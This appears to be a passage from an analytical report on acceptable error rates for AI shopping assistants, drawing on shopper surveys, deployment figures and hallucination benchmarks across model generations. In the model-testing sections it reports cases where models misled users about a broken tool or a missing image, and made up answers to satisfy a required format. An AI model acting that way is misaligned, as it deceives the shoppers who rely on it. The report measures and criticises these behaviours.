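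The acceptable error rate depends on whose losses are counted. If the seller bears only $15 of the $40 loss and the shopper bears the rest, a seller that counts only its own losses will set the limit at about 6% instead of 2.4%. A developer whose general assistant describes other companies' products may bear almost none of the loss, so nearly any error rate would be acceptable under the formula. This doesn't justify a high error rate, but it helps explain why a merchant shouldn't assume that a developer's standard for accuracy matches its own.

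### What the formula leaves out

A single figure for c works badly when most errors cost little but a few cost a great deal. Most people who get the wrong vacuum return it, but a false claim about an allergen or a child's car seat can injure someone. Suppose one in a thousand of the false claims that shoppers act on leads to a $50,000 loss. The average loss then rises from $40 to about $90, and the limit for product questions falls from 2.4% to 1.1%. A test of a few hundred answers would almost certainly not include such a case, so the seller would keep using $40. For safety claims like these, having the assistant quote the manufacturer's text or decline to answer makes more sense than looking for an acceptable error rate.

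The formula also assigns no cost to errors that the shopper catches, although the trust experiment by Abbas and his colleagues suggests that they have one. Checking protects the shopper's money, but she also learns from it that the assistant is unreliable. A seller can add a cost for errors that shoppers notice and don't act on. With an invented cost of $1 per error, the limit for product questions falls to 1.7%.

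Legal exposure is harder to estimate, because one wrong answer to one customer can break European consumer law. The seller doesn't count the sales that honest competitors lose.

### Several claims in one answer

Shoppers receive answers, and an answer usually contains several claims. If each of n claims has the same chance p of being false, and the errors are independent, the chance that all of them are true is (1 − p)^n. The response error rate, the share of answers with at least one false claim, is therefore

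1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of an assistant's claims are false, 9.6% of its answers with ten claims will contain at least one false claim. A table comparing three vacuums on price, filter, weight, noise and warranty makes 15 claims, and 14% of such tables would contain an error. To keep errors to 1% of ten-claim answers, the assistant would need an error rate of about 0.1% per claim. So a vendor that advertises "99% accuracy" needs to say whether it counted claims or answers.

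The same arithmetic applies to shopping agents. An agent may earn more per purchase than an assistant earns per answer, because it saves the shopper the errand. If a correct purchase is worth $1 and a bad one still costs $40, the agent breaks even when 2.4% of its purchases go wrong. If a purchase is correct only when the agent gets ten facts right, including the edition, price, seller and delivery date, it can get each fact wrong only about 0.25% of the time to stay within that limit.

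In practice, errors are rarely independent. An assistant that mistakes a product's standard edition for the pet edition may get the price, filter, weight and accessories wrong together. Imagine 1,000 answers with ten claims each, of which 100 claims are false. If the errors fall in 100 different answers, 10% of the answers contain an error. If they all fall in ten answers, only 1% do. The claim error rate is 1% in both cases. Because the response error rate can't be calculated from it without knowing how the errors cluster, a tester has to count both the false claims and the answers that contain them.

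Clustering can also make the break-even formula overestimate the loss, because the formula counts the full loss for each false claim that a shopper acts on. If ten false claims about the wrong edition lead to one $40 return, the formula gives a loss of $400. Clusters across shoppers can make it underestimate the loss. If a shop uploads a faulty product feed on the morning of a sale, its assistant may give thousands of people the same wrong price within hours. The average error rate for the year may still look excellent, but the complaints all arrive on one day, and a regulator is more likely to notice them than the same number spread over the year. Clusters also make small tests less informative, because the answers to 50 questions about one vacuum are weak evidence of accuracy on the rest of the catalogue.

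### Errors by people and shops

An assistant that makes some mistakes can still improve on what a shop already has, because people who answer customers' questions make mistakes too. In 2004 the US Government Accountability Office made 420 calls to the helpline for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older Americans, asking each of six questions 70 times. The helpline answered 61% of the calls accurately and 29% inaccurately, and the other 10% got no answer.

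Shops also misstate prices. In the 1990s the US Federal Trade Commission and other agencies compared advertised and shelf prices with the prices charged at the till. They found errors on about one item in 21 in 1996 and one in 30 in 1998. The model inspection procedure that many American states follow passes a store if at least 98% of the sampled prices are right, a rare example of an official tolerance for false product information. The 2% error rate it allows is eight times the 0.25% in the table, but a wrong price at the till typically costs a shopper a few dollars rather than $40. With a loss of $5, the formula also gives about 2%.

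These figures are decades old, and neither comes from an online shop. Medicare's rules are also harder to explain than a vacuum's features. Still, the figures show that a seller shouldn't assume its staff or its price labels are right 99% of the time. It can find out by testing the assistant, the support desk and the product pages with the same questions and checking all the answers against the same verified record.

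The comparison can also make the limit stricter. If the product page and search box already give shoppers help worth v per question, the assistant has to provide more than v to be worth adding, and the limit becomes (g − v)/(g + h × c). With an invented value of three cents for v, the limit for product questions falls from 2.4% to about 1%. The limit falls more for questions that a clear product page answers in one line than for comparisons across six brands, where the page helps less.

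Human and machine errors also spread differently. A support worker who misunderstands the refund policy misleads the customers she speaks to, while an assistant working from a wrong policy page may mislead everyone who asks. But the seller can correct that page once, whereas it has to retrain staff one by one. The same error rate can therefore carry different risks, depending on how quickly the seller finds a repeated error.

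### How much shoppers check

In the formula, h has the most influence, and surveys give a rough idea of its value. Product.ai, which The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026) describes as a startup that checks product claims against evidence, surveyed American online shoppers. Business Journal Daily reports that 43% had used an AI assistant to research a purchase in the past 90 days, and 86% of those who use AI check its recommendation against another source before buying. When asked the most they would spend based on an AI recommendation alone, 42% of all shoppers said less than $25, over 60% said $50 or less, and only 5% said more than $500. Shoppers ranked AI sixth of seven sources for trust, ahead of only YouTube creators.

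Product.ai benefits if people believe that AI advice needs checking, and neither Business Journal Daily nor EMARKETER's *AI product recommendations still require trust-building across channels* gives the survey's sample size. But other surveys had similar findings. In April 2026, the consultancy L.E.K. surveyed 2,650 Americans who use AI for purchases. Its *Thanks to AI, Consumers Are Arriving at Brand and Retailer Sites* reports that 94% validate what AI tells them before they buy, even though 66% believe the tools are accurate. *AI shopping assistants growing in popularity, but consumer trust still lags* (Hanford-Ostmann and Liebergen, Scripps News, 2026) adds that shoppers check especially when a purchase is expensive or concerns their health.

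If between 86% and 94% of shoppers check, and every check catches the error, then h is between 6% and 14%. With the invented gain of $0.05 and loss of $40, the limit for product questions is between about 2% and 0.9%. Both assumptions are generous, because people tend to overstate how careful they are, and someone who reads two reviews can say they verified a recommendation without having looked up the filter.

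*When AI Guides the Shopping Journey* is a report by the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade body for digital advertising. For the study, 150 American AI users recorded their screens and talked through more than 450 shopping sessions, and another 600 consumers answered a survey. After consulting AI, 95% of shoppers took at least one more step online before ending the session. They took an average of 3.8 steps afterwards, compared with 1.6 before. The IAB interprets the extra steps as a sign that shoppers want reassurance, and tells its members, who sell advertising, that these are good moments to reach shoppers. Some of the steps must have been part of making a purchase, since a person who has chosen a vacuum in a chat window usually has to visit a store's website to buy it.

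The study's breakdown by type of fact is more useful. On retailers' sites, 76% of AI shoppers look into prices and deals, 44% into variants such as colour, size or model, 29% into specifications, compatibility or fit, and 8% into returns or the warranty. So shoppers most often check prices, where errors are easiest to notice anyway because the checkout shows the price. They probably won't discover that a refund policy was invented until they need a refund. If everyone who doesn't check a fact acted on it, h would be 24% for prices and 92% for returns, and the limits would be about 0.5% and 0.14%. That exaggerates the gap, since many shoppers had probably received no claim about returns to check. Still, a seller that used the survey-wide checking rate for every type of fact would be too lenient on policies.

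Shoppers also check more when a product is expensive. According to the IAB, they take one or two steps after using AI for products under $50, two or three for those between $50 and $199, and four to six for those at $200 or more. This partly offsets the larger loss from a wrong expensive purchase. Shoppers check cheap products less, so false claims about them are more likely to mislead buyers, though each mistake loses them less money.

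Where people check a chatbot's claims also matters. L.E.K. found that 48% of its respondents turned to search, 47% to reviews and 41% to retailers' websites. But 73% of AI-assisted shoppers also use AI answers within search results. Someone who checks a chatbot's claim against an AI summary above the search results may be comparing two models that drew on the same mistaken page, in which case their agreement would add little evidence that the claim is true.

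### What deployment shows

Amazon's shopping assistant, launched as Rufus and now called Alexa for Shopping, is the largest deployment with published figures. The name change reached Japan on 12 November 2026 (AiSeek, *Amazon renames shopping AI in Japan*, 2026). More than 400 million customers used the assistant in the year to October 2026, and interactions grew by 570% (Herrera, *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'*, 2026). Active users nearly doubled in the second quarter (Wassel, *Amazon customers are embracing Alexa for Shopping*, 2026). Chief executive Andy Jassy told investors that American customers who use the assistant spend 50% more per order than those who don't.

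Growth like this is some evidence of accuracy, since a system would struggle to grow if users noticed that it regularly misled them, but the 400 million counts customers who tried the assistant once as well as those who rely on it every week. The spending figure is even weaker evidence. People are more likely to ask for help with a $300 vacuum than with a pack of dustbags, so users would probably spend more per order even if the assistant had no effect. A shopper who buys a more expensive vacuum because the assistant invented a feature also raises the figure until she returns it. Return rates for customers who did and didn't use the assistant would be better evidence, particularly if Amazon offered it to a random half of them.

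OpenAI's attempt to sell products inside ChatGPT went less well. Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the company launched Instant Checkout on 29 September 2025. American users could buy from Etsy sellers without leaving the chat, and OpenAI planned to add merchants on the e-commerce platform Shopify. Buyers confirmed the delivery details and paid in the app, while merchants handled fulfilment, returns and support, according to Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026). Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* dates the feature's quiet removal to 4 March 2026, less than six months after its launch. On 24 March, OpenAI announced that merchants could use their own checkouts, although its documentation still listed Instant Checkout for approved partners, according to TechInformed's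 *OpenAI refocuses ChatGPT shopping on discovery*.

The companies attributed this to problems other than the accuracy of ChatGPT's product facts. OpenAI's *Powering product discovery in ChatGPT* cites a lack of flexibility in the first version. Walmart's Daniel Danker said that shoppers were three times less likely to complete a purchase inside ChatGPT than after clicking through to Walmart's website, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026). Briefly's *Why Walmart and OpenAI Are Shaking Up Their Agentic Shopping Deal*, citing Wired, reports that he thought the main problem was that people had to buy each item separately and feared receiving five boxes. Both companies had reason to prefer an explanation about software design to one about trust. Shoppers may also have wanted to see the product page before paying, and the conversion figures can't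 distinguish between these explanations.

OpenAI returned to payments on 13 November 2026 with ChatGPT Wallet. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a service that lets agents pay without seeing the user's card details and requires a security check for every purchase. Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) reports that the first users are American subscribers to the Pro plan and that users must also authorise each purchase. Authorisation keeps h below 100% because the shopper can catch errors in facts she sees when approving, such as the total price. She won't notice a missing HEPA filter unless she opens the product page, and the security check won't catch it either, because it only establishes who is paying.

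Purchases through agents are still uncommon, but they aren't all small. Only 8% of L.E.K.'s respondents had ever completed a purchase entirely through an agent, without visiting a brand's or retailer's site. Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* reports that three-quarters of respondents to its April survey in the United States, Britain and Canada said they were uncomfortable with letting an agent buy and pay autonomously. Yet Herrera reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than a quarter of the people using Meta's agent, Muse, shop with it, and that their average purchase exceeds $200. Those users are early adopters, and we can't tell from the average how many of them reviewed the order first. *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Jassy as calling the experience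 of using outside companies' agents "still not great, nor more convenient" than going directly to a retailer. He isn't a neutral judge, because Amazon had blocked Muse about a month earlier.

The wide use of these assistants could be taken as proof that they are accurate enough. Hundreds of millions of people have tried them on real purchases, and 85% of L.E.K.'s respondents said AI had improved their shopping. Among people who don't use AI for shopping, only 4% gave a poor experience as their main reason. Shoppers are spending their own money, so their choices should count for something against a laboratory test that treats every wrong product weight or noise level as a failure.

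The other reading is that shoppers are willing to use AI assistants because they check the answers. This explains more of the evidence, including why nearly all of L.E.K.'s respondents checked AI even though most believed it was accurate. It also fits the formula, under which an assistant that is wrong 2% of the time can be worth using when shoppers catch 95% of its errors. The popularity of such an assistant is evidence that it is accurate enough for shoppers who check its answers, but almost no evidence about whether it could buy products without review. With the invented figures, buying without review requires an error rate about 20 times lower.

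Shoppers may come to check assistants' claims less often. In L.E.K.'s survey, 31% of AI users said they had largely decided what to buy before reaching a brand's or retailer's site, up from 26% for a similar purchase two years earlier. Over roughly the same period, average visits to the retail and brand sites that L.E.K. tracked became 6% shorter. Neither figure measures checking directly, but people tend to check less as a system becomes more reliable. If an assistant's error rate fell from 2% to 1% while the share of false claims that shoppers acted on rose from 5% to 10%, a seller that loses $40 each time a shopper acts on a false claim would still lose four cents per claim on average.

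## What successive model generations show

Newer models have mostly made fewer errors than their predecessors, which makes the limits in the previous section easier to meet. The improvement has not occurred at every generation, and its size depends on the test. Scores are comparable only if they come from the same test, and developers change their tests often. If a model is wrong on 5% of last year's questions and its successor is wrong on 1% of this year's, the new questions may simply be easier.

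Testers also define "hallucination rate" differently. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, gets 60 right and 10 wrong, and says it doesn't know the other 30. Some testers would divide the 10 wrong answers by all 100 questions and report a rate of 10%. Another widely used method divides them by the 40 questions the model didn't get right, which gives 25%. This second figure, the non-abstention error rate, measures how often a model that lacks the right answer gives a wrong one instead of saying it doesn't know.

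### OpenAI's checks on ChatGPT prompts

The figures closest to ordinary use come from OpenAI, which publishes a system card, a report on a model's testing, with each major release. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing switched on. A model grader, which is a language model that judges other models' answers, searched the web to check the factual claims. The claim error rate includes minor and major errors, while the response error rate counts only answers with at least one major error. The card's chart, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, gives these results:

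| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| GPT-5 main, its successor | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 Thinking, its successor | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

The slower reasoning model improved much more than the fast one. GPT-5 main made 26% fewer errors per claim than GPT-4o, while GPT-5 Thinking made 65% fewer than o3. GPT-5 main also made fewer claims per answer, so each answer had fewer chances to contain an error.

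The response error rates understate the problem for sellers because they leave out minor errors. GPT-5 Thinking made about one false claim for every three answers, but only one answer in 21 had an error that the grader considered major. In a long answer about vacuum cleaners, a grader might well treat naming the wrong filter as minor, even though it would matter to a shopper with a dust allergy.

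The grader makes mistakes too. When people independently assessed the claims it had extracted, they agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. Even so, measuring small error rates requires a very accurate grader. Suppose a grader wrongly marks 2% of true claims as false and misses a fifth of the false ones. The measured error rate would be about 2.8% for a model whose true rate is 1%. If the next model halved its errors, the measured rate would fall only to about 2.4%.

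OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) charts the results of a similar test of GPT-5.2. The news site Aigazine gives values for three model generations, apparently with browsing on. The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025) repeats figures from Mashable that appear to show the share of answers containing an error with browsing off.

| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error | Answers with an error, browsing off |
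|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% | 10.9% |

GPT-5.1 was therefore slightly worse than GPT-5 when both could browse, and clearly better when neither could. The upgrade would have helped a shop whose assistant relies on memory but slightly hurt one whose assistant always looks things up.

GPT-5 Thinking appears in both tables. Between August and December, its claim error rate fell from 4.5% to 1.1%, while its response error rate rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. OpenAI notes that it may retest a later version of an older model, but a change in the prompts or grading is a likelier explanation, because a small update would be unlikely to move the two rates so far in opposite directions. GPT-4o's 12.9% and GPT-5.2's 0.8% come from different tables, so the sixteenfold difference between them is not a measured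 improvement.

OpenAI also described GPT-5.2 in two ways. The system card calls it "on par with (or slightly better)" than its predecessors. In the launch announcement, OpenAI made the stronger claim that responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports that the share of responses with errors fell from 8.8% to 6.2%, with search on and the model reasoning for as long as its settings allowed. Most shoppers ask quick questions and won't get that much reasoning.

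For the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI used a classifier to pick out prompts in five domains, including business and marketing research. With browsing on, fewer than 1% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were wrong in each domain. That's encouraging for questions about companies, though market research is a different task from finding a regional dealer's refund policy.

### Harder tests in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI switched to testing models on prompts where they were more likely to fail. It tested GPT-5.5, its spring release, on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, which presumably means that 23% fewer of them were false. But its answers contained an error only 3% less often, because each answer made more claims. If errors are independent, about a quarter more claims per answer would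 be enough to produce this result. A retailer that switches to a more accurate model should therefore check whether its answers are also longer.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, points out in *GPT 5.5* that a test like this should slightly favour any new model, because it consists of cases that earlier models failed. If two models were equally accurate but failed on different questions, the older one would do worse on a collection of its own failures. This bias makes small improvements hard to trust, though the test still has some use.

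OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) tested factual accuracy on flagged conversations, ChatGPT prompts that depend heavily on facts, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. It counted answers with any factual error, whereas the 2025 cards counted only those with major errors. OpenAI warns that the resulting error rates don't reflect how often ChatGPT is wrong in normal use.

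OpenAI's August update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), compares two new models with GPT-5.5 Instant on the same three sets. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors on all three. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna matched that on the set of medical, legal and financial questions but made only about 30% fewer errors on the other two. OpenAI gave Sol to paying subscribers and a different default model, probably Luna, to free users. A merchant who tests an assistant through a paid account may see fewer errors than many of their customers.

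GPT-6 Astra followed in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations flagged by users. The gains were largest when the model had little time to reason, which should help with shoppers' quick questions. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol on an internal hallucination benchmark.

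Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared those two numbers across archived copies of the announcement. Astra's rate went from 4.2% to 2% and was back at 4.2% by the next day, while Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the model version, its tools and the particular run. Noise of that size matters little for a score of 60%, but 2% and 4.2% fall on opposite sides of the 2.4% limit in the earlier example about product questions. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card did not give the number of test items, so an outsider can't work out how much of the difference might be chance.

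Astra did better than Sol in every version of the announcement, and I see no good reason to doubt that it makes fewer errors. The benchmark supports that comparison, but it doesn't show that 4.2% of Astra's statements about vacuums would be false. The recent updates listed on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page include no system card for GPT-6.2 Astra.

### What models do when they don't know

OpenAI's tests combine a model's recall, its search ability and whether it declines to answer when it lacks the information. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models independently of their developers, measures recall and abstention without search. Models must answer its 6,000 questions from memory. A language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. They cover 42 topics in six domains: business; law;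 health; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics.

The test produces three scores. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. Abstaining neither adds nor deducts points. The third is the non-abstention error rate, which Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. It counts partial answers among those that the model didn't get right.

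Net scores on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* have risen fast. When the test came out in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. By September 2026, the leaderboard listed GPT-6 Astra at 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 43.

The non-abstention error rate was much less steady. Among OpenAI's models, it was about 82% for GPT-5, 52% for GPT-5.1, 81% for GPT-5.2, 86% for GPT-5.5, 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The GPT-5.5 figure is calculated from the 57% accuracy and net score of 20 that Artificial Analysis recorded. Those results mean the model must have answered about 37% of the questions wrongly, which is 86% of the 43% it didn't get right.

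A shop that upgraded from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025 therefore got a model much more likely to guess when it lacked the answer. Yet in OpenAI's own figures, GPT-5.2 made fewer errors than GPT-5.1, even with browsing off. Both results can be right because the questions differ. Most ChatGPT prompts concern things that a good model can answer correctly, so a model with slightly more knowledge will do better on them even if it guesses more often on the rest. AA-Omniscience consists of expert questions that models often can't answer. Questions about obscure products are probably closer to those, for the reasons given in the first section.

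The rate can also mislead on its own, because it leaves out the questions that a model gets right. In September 2026 MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, presumably because it declined almost everything it didn't know, which would have been most of the test. A model that answers every question and gets 90% right would have a rate of 100%, even though only 10% of its answers would be wrong. A seller should look at wrong answers as a share of all questions, which is accuracy minus the net score. GPT-6 Astra's net score of 44 and rate of 51% imply that it got about 63% of the questions right and 19% wrong, about half as many wrong answers as GPT-5.5 gave.

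In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the model graders for its overall index, which draws on AA-Omniscience among other tests, and reported slightly higher scores as a result. The change in graders may explain a gap of a point or two between a model tested in spring and one tested in autumn, but it could not explain a move from 92% to 51%.

The bigger change came in October, when Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* removed questions that no longer distinguished between models because nearly all of them did well. Most models score lower on version 1.1, which Artificial Analysis attributes to the change in questions, not to worse models. The company also compared 86 models' net scores on its public and private questions. The scores were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of 0.2 points. If developers had trained their models on the public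 questions, scores on those questions should have been noticeably higher.

### Two models with the same score

On version 1.1, Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both have a net score of about 46, but they reach it differently. Fable has the highest accuracy of any model, at 68%, so it must answer about 22% of the questions wrongly. Argon has the lowest error rate on the questions it answers, at 4%, so it gets about 48% of all questions right and 2% wrong. The same calculation puts Gemini 4 Carbon, which has the highest net score at 54, between the two.

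| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 |

(The row for Carbon adds up to 101 because of rounding.)

Fable and Argon have the same net score because right and wrong answers are weighted equally. If a wrong answer does L times as much harm as a right one does good, the net benefit over 100 questions is 68 − 22L with Fable and 48 − 2L with Argon. Argon is better than Fable when L is above 1, and Carbon is better than both when L is between about 0.5 and 4.

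A shop's own assistant will nearly always have an L well above 4. In the earlier example of product questions, L was 40. Both models lose money at that level, but Fable loses the value of about eight correct answers per question and Argon about a third of one. A shop would want Argon for stating specifications or refund terms. Fable makes more sense where errors cost little, such as suggesting gift ideas or drafting product comparisons that an employee checks line by line.

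An "I don't know" has a cost if the shopper leaves or calls customer support, which the calculation so far leaves out. Suppose each unanswered question costs k times the value of a correct answer. Fable is then the better choice when L is less than 1 + 2k. If an unanswered question costs as much as a correct answer earns, the threshold rises from 1 to 3. At an L of 40, Fable is the better choice only if an unanswered question costs more than 19.5 times what a correct answer earns.

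A shop can also make abstentions less of a problem by giving the assistant a product feed to search. Argon's 50 unanswered questions are a serious drawback if the conversation ends there, but not if "I don't know" triggers a search. Fable's 22 wrong answers wouldn't trigger one, because the model answered instead of abstaining. For an assistant with search, a model that abstains when it lacks the answer may therefore be more useful than one that can answer more questions from memory. AA-Omniscience can't confirm this, since it tests models without search.

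The overall scores alone are also not enough for a seller to choose a model. When the test came out, three developers each had a model that led in at least one of the six domains. Business makes up only part of the total, so a model could lead overall because of its scores in law and medicine, which would be of little use to a shop.

### What web search changes

The *GPT-5 System Card* has the cleanest comparison of the same models with and without search. OpenAI used two public sets of prompts. LongFact prompts ask for detailed answers about concepts or specific objects, such as people and places, and FActScore prompts ask for biographies. OpenAI used o3 to list the factual claims in each answer and check them on the web, marking each one true, false or unsure. The claim error rates below are from the card's charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination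 Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

| Prompts | o3 without search | o3 with search | GPT-5 Thinking without search | GPT-5 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 5.9% | 4.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Objects | 7.9% | 5.1% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Biographies | 24.2% | 5.7% | 3.7% | 1.0% |

Search helped most with biographies, where it removed about three-quarters of both models' errors. The dates and places in biographies are arbitrary facts, like product specifications, so search should help a lot with specifications too. Search helped less with concepts, where the models already knew most of what they needed.

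The table also shows that a better model can matter more than search. On all three sets, GPT-5 Thinking without search made fewer errors than o3 with search. o3 also graded the answers, but that probably doesn't explain the result, since a model seems more likely to miss errors in its own answers than to flag errors that aren't there.

GPT-5 looks much less accurate when it answers short, direct questions from memory. On SimpleQA without web access, GPT-5 Thinking got 55% of the questions right and 40% wrong, against 54% and 46% for o3, and 44% and 52% for GPT-4o. GPT-5 Thinking was therefore barely better than o3 on these questions, although it made a fifth as many errors in long answers. In a long answer, a model can leave out facts it is unsure of, whereas a question about the capacity of a dustbag calls for one particular fact. Low error rates on open-ended prompts are therefore weak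 evidence of accuracy on product questions, unless the assistant looks up the answer.

Models with web search also still make many errors on hard questions. HalluHard, a test published in early 2026, uses multi-turn conversations about court cases, research, medical guidelines and programming to check whether the sources a model cites support its claims. Web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's error rate from about 60% to about 30%. The models often found a relevant page but then attributed claims to it that it didn't contain.

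In OpenAI's tests, newer models were less likely to mislead users when a tool or image was missing. The *GPT-5 System Card* reports that when the browsing tool was broken, o3 misled the user in 61% of tasks that required browsing, and GPT-5 Thinking in 11%. When questions referred to an image that wasn't there, the rates were 87% and 9%. At that rate, a shopper whose photo of a vacuum failed to upload would usually have got a confident answer about it from o3. In OpenAI's similar test in 2026, with the search tool unavailable, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

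Progress on this was also uneven. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 Thinking was more likely than earlier models to make up answers about missing images, partly because some prompts strictly required a particular output format, such as a single integer. The model prioritized following the format over saying that the image was missing. Shops often set similar requirements when they connect an assistant to their software, for example that every reply fill a numerical price field. Allowing that field to be empty would be safer.

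### Other general tests

SimpleQA Verified, from Google, is a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions from SimpleQA. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of one of Anthropic's system cards, reports that Claude Mythos Preview answered 70.2% of them correctly. The digest also covers questions with a false premise, such as how to wash the filter of a vacuum that doesn't have one. Mythos Preview rejected the premise 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Shoppers often make such assumptions, and an assistant that accepts one in five of them would confirm many features that don't exist.

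FACTS, a group of four tests that Google DeepMind published in December 2025, covers answering from memory, answering with search, answering questions about images, and answering from a supplied document. Gemini 3 Pro led with about 69% overall but got less than half of the image questions right. The image score is a year old and newer models have surely improved on it, but it is still a reason to test photographs separately if shoppers can send them.

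Vectara, which sells tools for grounding and for detecting hallucinations, measures how often models add unsupported information when they summarise a document. On its original set of short documents, the best models did so in about 1% of summaries. In late 2025 Vectara switched to longer and more difficult documents, and several leading reasoning models went above 10%. The increase reflects the harder documents rather than a decline in the models. A shop's documents can vary just as much, from a short page with a table of specifications to a 40-page warranty, so a single figure for "grounded accuracy" wouldn't cover both.

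### Invented software packages

Researchers have run few tests of product names in the same form on models from different years. One exception covers software packages, the free components that programmers install by name. When a model writes code, its output sometimes includes instructions to install a package that doesn't exist. These errors are unusually easy to check because public registries list every package, so a tester needs neither a model grader nor a judgement about what counts as major.

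In 2024 Joseph Spracklen and colleagues used 16 models to generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, then checked whether the packages named in them existed in the registries. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. Many of the invented names came up again when the researchers repeated the same prompt. This repetition is dangerous because an attacker can register a name that models often invent and wait for programmers to install the package.

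A 2026 repeat of the study found rates between 3.63% and 5.02% of package mentions. All of the newer models did better than the average commercial model of 2024, so the weaker end of the market has improved. But the best newer model was no better than GPT-4 Turbo had been two years earlier, even though the best scores on most other tests rose a great deal in that time.

This is the most worrying result in the section for anyone who sells products, because package names, like product names, are arbitrary, built from common words, and easy to imitate. If most packages for a purpose follow a naming pattern, a model can invent a plausible name that nobody has published, just as it can invent a plausible "Pro" or "Pet" edition of a vacuum. Models with greater general knowledge still seem to make this mistake.

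Fewer invented package names reach users than the rates suggest, because a current coding agent usually tries to install the package, gets an error and picks another. A shopping assistant can do the equivalent by checking each product name against the catalogue before it answers. The check takes little computation and doesn't depend on the model, and the package results suggest that a shop shouldn't wait for a better model to make it unnecessary. It wouldn't catch false claims about real products.

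### From general tests to shopping questions

About 0.8% of the claims GPT-5.2 Thinking made with browsing on ordinary ChatGPT prompts were wrong. A shopping assistant with the same error rate would be well within the hypothetical 2.4% limit for product questions, but its rate would be more than three times the 0.25% limit for prices and policies stated in the seller's name. Later models have probably reduced the rate further, but OpenAI's newer tests can't show by how much.

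That supposition is generous, because ChatGPT's users ask about history, cooking and their homework, and much of what they ask about changes less often than prices do. A model grader that checks a price on the web may also find the same outdated review that misled the assistant and mark the answer correct, or find a newer price and mark as wrong an answer that was right when the assistant gave it. OpenAI's method works well for facts that many reliable pages agree on, but a shop needs little help to answer questions about those facts.

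The general tests are more useful for choosing between models than for predicting an error rate. A merchant who sees that Argon answers 2% of hard questions wrongly and Fable answers 22% wrongly has good reason to try Argon first. Testing on the shop's own data could still reverse the order, for instance if Argon declined to state prices that were plainly in the feed.

Differences between model generations also give sellers reason to be careful with upgrades. If a shop had set up its assistant to search whenever the model answered "I don't know", the assistant would have searched less often and guessed more after the move from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. The supplier's headline figures would not have shown this change, so the shop would need to rerun its own questions each time the model changes.

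## Checking what assistants say about companies

A company can most easily start with questions about itself, since it knows the answers. It lists the facts, writes questions about them, collects the assistants' answers, compares these with its records and classifies the errors. Published audits show that the choices it makes at each step can change the error rate severalfold. Most of the auditors also sell a remedy. Seer Interactive is a marketing agency that works on how AI describes its clients, Searchable sells software that monitors such descriptions, and Empirank is a research firm in answer engine optimisation, the practice of getting assistants to mention a brand. All of them gain when companies worry about false claims, although some of their results are reassuring.

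### Listing the facts and writing the questions

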